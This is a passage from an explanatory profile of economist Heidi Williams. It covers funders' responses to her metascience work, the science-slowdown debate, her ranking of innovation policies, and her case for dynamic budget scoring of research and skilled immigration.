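The clearest response came from the NSF, which paid the NBER to set up a study group to advise on the NSF's Regional Innovation Engines, a program that supports innovation in particular parts of the country. Williams led the group with Jorge Guzman of Columbia and Scott Stern of MIT. The NSF also partnered with the IFP to test new ways of funding research, though it is unclear how much of that was due to Williams. Some funders told her and her coauthors privately that Azoulay's results had led them to fund more people and fewer projects. Outsiders cannot check this, and the coauthors conceded that project grants were still by far the norm.

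The Patent and Trademark Office went further than either science agency by creating a unit to run randomised trials on its procedures. Its staff described the unit at a National Academy of Sciences workshop that Williams helped organise, but the office's earlier trials had inspired them. There are fewer examples at the NIH. In early 2025, rebuilding.tech's *Experimenting with NIH Funding* was still proposing a centre that would run experiments on how the agency awards its money.

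Delays at the NIH have since got worse, for reasons she did not foresee in her op-ed. By the end of February 2026, the agency had made 66 percent fewer new awards than in the same part of the 2021–24 fiscal years, according to the Association of American Universities' *What is “Slow Spending?”*. The association, whose members depend on this money, blamed a government shutdown, staff shortages, and then holds imposed by the White House budget office. Faster peer review would do little to shorten those holds. A health department spokesman told *The Washington Post*, in a story republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the shutdown was responsible and that the NIH was catching up.

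### Is science really slowing down?

Much of the interest in metascience comes from a worry that science is producing fewer breakthroughs than it should. Cole Donovan (2026), in *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*, called the evidence for this "relatively weak" and such arguments "easily weaponized". A government that wants to cut university research could cite a slowdown as proof that the money is wasted.

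Donovan was answering Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who had told the economist Tyler Cowen that science was slowing and that the private sector should play a larger part. Donovan replied that private sources already provide three-quarters of research and development spending, and that businesses' share of basic research funding has grown from 19 percent in 2000 to a third. Any slowdown therefore happened while industry's role was growing.

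The criticism is relevant to Williams's work, though it is not aimed at her. Cowen co-founded Fast Grants and was on the J-PAL initiative's advisory committee, and J-PAL launched the initiative with the claim that discoveries today "appear to be less fundamental" than earlier ones. Williams was more guarded, writing in the NIH collection that the share of "disruptive" papers, meaning those that displace earlier work, "arguably continues to decline".

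There is better evidence that output per scientist has fallen than that total output has fallen. Patrick Collison, the other founder of Fast Grants, said on *Metascience 101* that the number of scientists had grown perhaps twentyfold since the Second World War. But when he and Michael Nielsen asked about 1,000 scientists to rate Nobel-winning discoveries, the ratings stayed roughly constant over time, with a slight decline in physics. Collison took no position on whether total progress had slowed.

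Even a real decline in discoveries per scientist would be a poor argument for cuts. If discoveries are getting harder, keeping up the same pace takes more researchers. Collison replied that the most recently added scientists may be less productive, so hiring more would help less. Williams's case for spending more does not depend on who is right, because it is based on research being worth more to society than it earns for those who pay for it.

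### Her role now

Williams was still the IFP's director of science policy in spring 2026. By August, Brookings listed her as a "distinguished metascience fellow" at the IFP instead. The IFP does not seem to have announced the change, so its exact date is uncertain.

She has probably also stopped co-chairing J-PAL's Science for Progress initiative. J-PAL named her as co-chair in 2025, but neither her current Brookings biography nor a mid-2026 one from the Economic Strategy Group mentions the post. The initiative itself may have closed. It was missing from the list in J-PAL's *Iniciativas* in late 2026, although that list may be incomplete.

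## Which innovation policies does she favour, and how would she count their cost?

The best guide to the policies Williams favours is *A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation* (Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams, 2019), a review she wrote with the economists Nicholas Bloom of Stanford and John Van Reenen, then at MIT. The three asked how a policymaker with limited money and political capital should try to promote innovation. Bloom told Savchuk (2019), in *The Five Best Policies to Promote Innovation*, that he had wanted such a guide since 2001, when he advised the British treasury. He said ministers there heard from one lobby after another, each bringing only the evidence for its own policy.

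### Why firms do too little research

Firms hold back on research because rivals can use the results, but competition can also push them to do too much of it. A drug company may spend billions on a medicine that is barely better than a rival's and still take most of the rival's customers, which benefits its shareholders a great deal but helps patients very little.

Bloom and colleagues concluded that the first effect is much larger. They relied partly on a study of three decades of data on American firms, which put the return on research at about 60 percent for society and 15 percent for the firm that pays for it. Bloom and Van Reenen co-wrote that study, but many others also find that society gains more than the firm. Zvi Griliches's famous 1958 estimate of a 700 percent annual return on hybrid corn research is less useful. He admitted that he had picked a success, so the figure doesn't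 show the return on research in general.

Inventors also struggle to raise money. A bank wants collateral, which an idea can't provide, and an investor who hears the idea in detail might steal it. Bloom and colleagues were more cautious about using this problem to justify subsidies, because governments often know less than investors about which projects are good.

### The light-bulb table

The review ends with a table of nine policies, which it calls a "highly subjective" reading of the evidence. "Quality" reflects the number of studies and how well they were designed, and "conclusiveness" is whether the results support a firm recommendation. The short run is about three or four years.

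| Policy | Quality of evidence | Conclusiveness | When benefits arrive | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research tax credits | High | High | Short run | Rises |
| Direct research grants | Medium | Medium | Medium run | Rises |
| Skilled immigration | High | High | Short to medium run | Falls |
| More science and engineering graduates | Medium | Medium | Long run | Falls |
| Trade and competition | High | Medium | Medium run | Rises |
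| Incentives for universities | Medium | Low | Medium run | Rises |
| Intellectual property reform | Medium | Low | Medium run | Unknown |
| "Moonshot" programs | Low | Low | Medium run | Unknown |
| Patent boxes | Medium | Medium | Not applicable | Rises |

A further column rates each policy's benefits against its costs, using up to three light bulbs. Tax credits and skilled immigration do especially well. So do trade and competition, which probably add less to innovation but cost the government little. Patent boxes, which tax income from patents at a lower rate, are the only policy rated negatively, because firms respond by moving their patents between countries rather than doing more research. Intellectual property reform is rated "unknown", although it is the subject Williams had studied most.

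Tax credits make research cheaper. If a firm can deduct 150 percent of its research spending from profits taxed at 20 percent, each dollar of research saves it 30 cents in tax instead of 20. Across many studies, a 10 percent fall in the cost of research leads firms to do at least 10 percent more of it in the long run. Some of the increase is other spending that firms relabel as research, and some is research that would otherwise have happened in another state. But patents and productivity also rise after a tax cut, so the credits seem to produce real innovation. In 2019 the US credit lowered the cost of research by only about 5 percent, compared with more than 30 percent in France, Portugal and Chile.

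Grants let a government choose the kind of research it pays for, including basic science that many firms can build on. They are harder to evaluate, because funders try to pick the best applicants, who might have done well anyway. One study compared scientists who narrowly won a large NIH grant with those who narrowly missed one. The winners published only about one extra paper over five years, probably because many of the losers found money elsewhere. Another study found that an extra $10 million of NIH funding led private firms to file 2.7 more patents. Bloom and colleagues named grants and tax credits as the most effective policies in the short run, which does not quite fit the "medium run" in their table.

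Skilled immigration increases the number of people who can do research. If a country had a fixed number of scientists, more research money would only raise their pay. In the United States, immigrants made up 18 percent of workers aged 25 and over but held 28 percent of the more valuable patents. One study found that when immigrant graduates' share of the population rises by one percentage point, patents per person rise by 9 to 18 percent.

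The "high" grade for conclusiveness looks a little generous, however. A study of visa lotteries, which randomly decided which firms got a skilled worker, found smaller effects than earlier work had. Another study found that American mathematicians published less after Soviet mathematicians arrived in the 1990s, although the two groups were competing for a limited number of journal pages and university jobs.

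People still teach from the table. In October 2026 Esche reprinted it, with its seven-year-old grades, in *John Van Reenen on Innovation Policy* to introduce a lecture in an online course. He called it "legendary (at least in my circles)", but he works in innovation policy and has collaborated with Williams, so those circles are sympathetic to her work.

### What a budget score leaves out

A policy can be good value for society and still fail in Congress because of its official cost estimate. When members bargain over a large package, bills that appear to save money have an advantage, and the parts that cost money are often cut first. Williams and Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of the CBO, address this problem in *A serious case for dynamic scoring* (Elmendorf and Williams, 2023), an essay that the Institute for Progress republished.

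The CBO estimates a bill's effect on spending, and the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimate its effect on revenue. Both allow for changes in behaviour, such as more people getting a flu vaccine if a bill makes it cheaper. But they normally assume that the bill won't change the size of the economy, an assumption that is dropped in dynamic scoring.

Suppose Congress spends $10 billion on research this year, and from the sixth year onwards the resulting discoveries add $6 billion a year to the economy. If the government collects 20 cents of tax on each extra dollar, it receives $1.2 billion a year, or $6 billion by the end of the ten years that a score usually covers. A conventional score would tell Congress that the research costs $10 billion, but a dynamic score would subtract the extra tax revenue and put the cost at $4 billion.

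The convention can make skilled immigration look like a cost when it actually saves the government money. If estimators assume the economy can't grow, every dollar a new immigrant earns must come out of someone else's pay, so they count no extra tax, but they still count the benefits immigrants receive. In 2022 the CBO therefore reported that a proposal to give more green cards (permanent residence) to people with advanced science and engineering degrees would cost $3.1 billion over ten years. A 2017 National Academies report found that skilled immigrants pay, on average, hundreds of thousands of dollars more in federal tax over their working lives than they receive in federal benefits.

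In her May 2024 lecture *Innovation and productivity policies* (Williams, 2024) at the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a London research institute, Williams said that the CBO had made no mistake and had followed procedures set by Congress. She compared two estimates of a similar green card proposal. The conventional method showed the deficit rising by $74 billion in the proposal's second decade, while a method that also counted the new residents' taxes showed it falling by $634 billion. The second decade is outside the usual ten-year period, and the saving depends partly on an assumption about when immigrants will bring in relatives. Williams said that her examples were about the size of the errors and were not a policy position.

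The House of Representatives already asks for dynamic estimates of bills whose budget effects exceed 0.25 percent of the economy in any year. Elmendorf had argued for a similar threshold in 2015. But Williams reported that since 2019 the CBO had done a dynamic analysis under this rule for only one bill, whose effects on the economy were negligible.

Elmendorf changed his mind, and in *Dynamic Scoring* (Elmendorf, Hubbard and Williams, 2024) he, Williams and Glenn Hubbard of Columbia suggested that Congress could lower the threshold or choose policy areas, such as research, for which the CBO could prepare its models in advance. They left the choice to Congress, and William Hoagland, who began his career at the CBO in 1976, complained in a published comment that they had not made clear what should replace the House rule.

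### The case against dynamic scoring

Elmendorf and colleagues argued that leaving a bill's effect on the economy out of an estimate amounts to predicting that it will be zero. They were answering the objection that the effect is uncertain and a bad estimate may be worse than none. They illustrated their point with an effect that is equally likely to be −1, 0, 1 or 2. An estimator who always says zero has a typical error of 1.2. One who can tell the low cases from the high ones, and guesses cautiously, has an error of 0.6. But one who gets the order right and exaggerates the size has an error of 1.6, which is worse than always saying zero. Their argument therefore works only where the evidence is good enough to keep estimators from exaggerating the effects too much.

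Delay is a more practical problem. If the discoveries in the invented example arrived in the ninth year instead of the sixth, the government would recover only $2.4 billion within the ten years. Williams and Elmendorf pointed to a study of the space race, which found that federal research had raised national output within ten years of the race's end. Dynamic estimates also take longer to produce, and Congress often wants answers quickly. For research, Elmendorf and colleagues proposed a standard spreadsheet showing the expected effect of an extra dollar at each agency, though they accepted that dynamic scores would still usually be slower.

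A dynamic score can also make a policy look more expensive. In 2021 the CBO estimated that the economic effects of an increase in infrastructure spending would reduce its cost by about a third if Congress paid for it by cutting other spending. If Congress borrowed the money, higher interest rates and lost private investment would instead raise the cost by about a quarter. If an advocate counts the growth from new research but ignores how the government pays for it, the estimate is incomplete.

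The most serious criticism came from Deborah Lucas, a former chief economist at the CBO, in her comment on the paper. She argued that members of Congress who agree on little else accept the CBO's numbers, partly because the rules leave little room for judgment. If the CBO counted growth, supporters of every program would claim that theirs produced it, and the agency would have to take sides. Elmendorf and colleagues answered that the CBO already makes contested judgments, for example about health insurance, and defends them by publishing its evidence. They added that it can also lose credibility by ignoring effects that everyone expects.

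Lucas proposed a compromise: scores would include a bill's direct effects on work, saving and investment but would still assume no change in overall productivity, which is how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. That would fix most of the problem with immigration scores. The CBO expected the recent surge in immigration to reduce deficits by nearly $900 billion over a decade, and about $600 billion of that came just from counting the additional people's taxes and benefits. The compromise would do little for research, whose main economic benefit is higher productivity. The case for changing immigration scores is therefore much stronger than the case for changing research scores, because it requires only that the CBO count the taxes of people whose benefits it already counts.

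### Drug prices

A policy can also save the government money and reduce innovation. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 allowed Medicare to negotiate the prices of some drugs. Days after it became law, Williams argued in *The Washington Post* that lower prices would help patients now but make new drugs less profitable to develop. The IFP republished the piece as *Drug Pricing Reforms Could Hurt Innovation* (2022). She wanted to keep the negotiations and offset the harm in three ways:

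- **A public fund.** About $20 billion would go towards medicines with high social value and little profit. The fund could offer prizes or pay for patent buyouts.
- **Twelve years without generic competition.** This would apply the later clock from her cancer paper to every new branded drug. Most already get 12 years, so the change would mainly help drugs that need long trials.
- **Experiments at the NIH.** Congress would increase the agency's funding and create a centre to test new ways of awarding it.

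Williams did not estimate how many drugs would be lost under the law, but the CBO had. It expected about 13 fewer over 30 years out of roughly 1,300, a loss of 1 percent. By that estimate, a $20 billion fund looks large for the size of the problem. The loss would matter even less if the missing drugs were the barely improved kind that Williams and her coauthors had criticised in 2019, but more if one of them were a major cancer treatment. Williams wrote that cutting cancer deaths by 1 percent would be worth nearly $500 billion, about five times what the law's drug provisions would save. That figure shows how valuable a breakthrough can be, but it is not evidence that the law would prevent one.

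### Her work for the CBO and Brookings

Williams wrote the dynamic scoring paper while a visiting scholar at the CBO. Her main publication on the subject since then is *Estimating the Budgetary and Economic Effects of Research Investments* (2025), an NBER working paper with Theresa Gullo, Benjamin Page and David Weiner. It adapts the CBO's infrastructure method to federal research. To use it, an analyst has to estimate how quickly agencies will spend the money, how private firms will respond, how much productivity will rise and when, and how the government will pay.

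The evidence on productivity has improved considerably since the 2019 review. Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens used past changes in the budgets of five federal agencies to estimate a return of 140 to 210 percent on government research. If their estimate is right, public research probably deserves a better grade than "medium".

For other policies, the evidence is still missing. In 2023 the CBO said it could not tell how many extra projects a bill to speed up energy permits would lead to. Williams has written about permits with CBO officials Joe Kile and Sam Papenfuss. As editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, she commissioned a 2024 article in which the CBO told economists what research it needed. In January 2026 she and Jeff Kling, the agency's research director, made a similar appeal for research at economics conferences.

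At Brookings, she works with the Hutchins Center, which studies fiscal and monetary policy. Brookings published the dynamic scoring paper in its economics journal, but she does not appear to have published anything through the fellowship in 2025 or 2026.

AI policy is one of nine topics in the course on economic growth that Williams co-teaches at Dartmouth, but she does not appear to have published a view on how AI will affect research, growth or public budgets.
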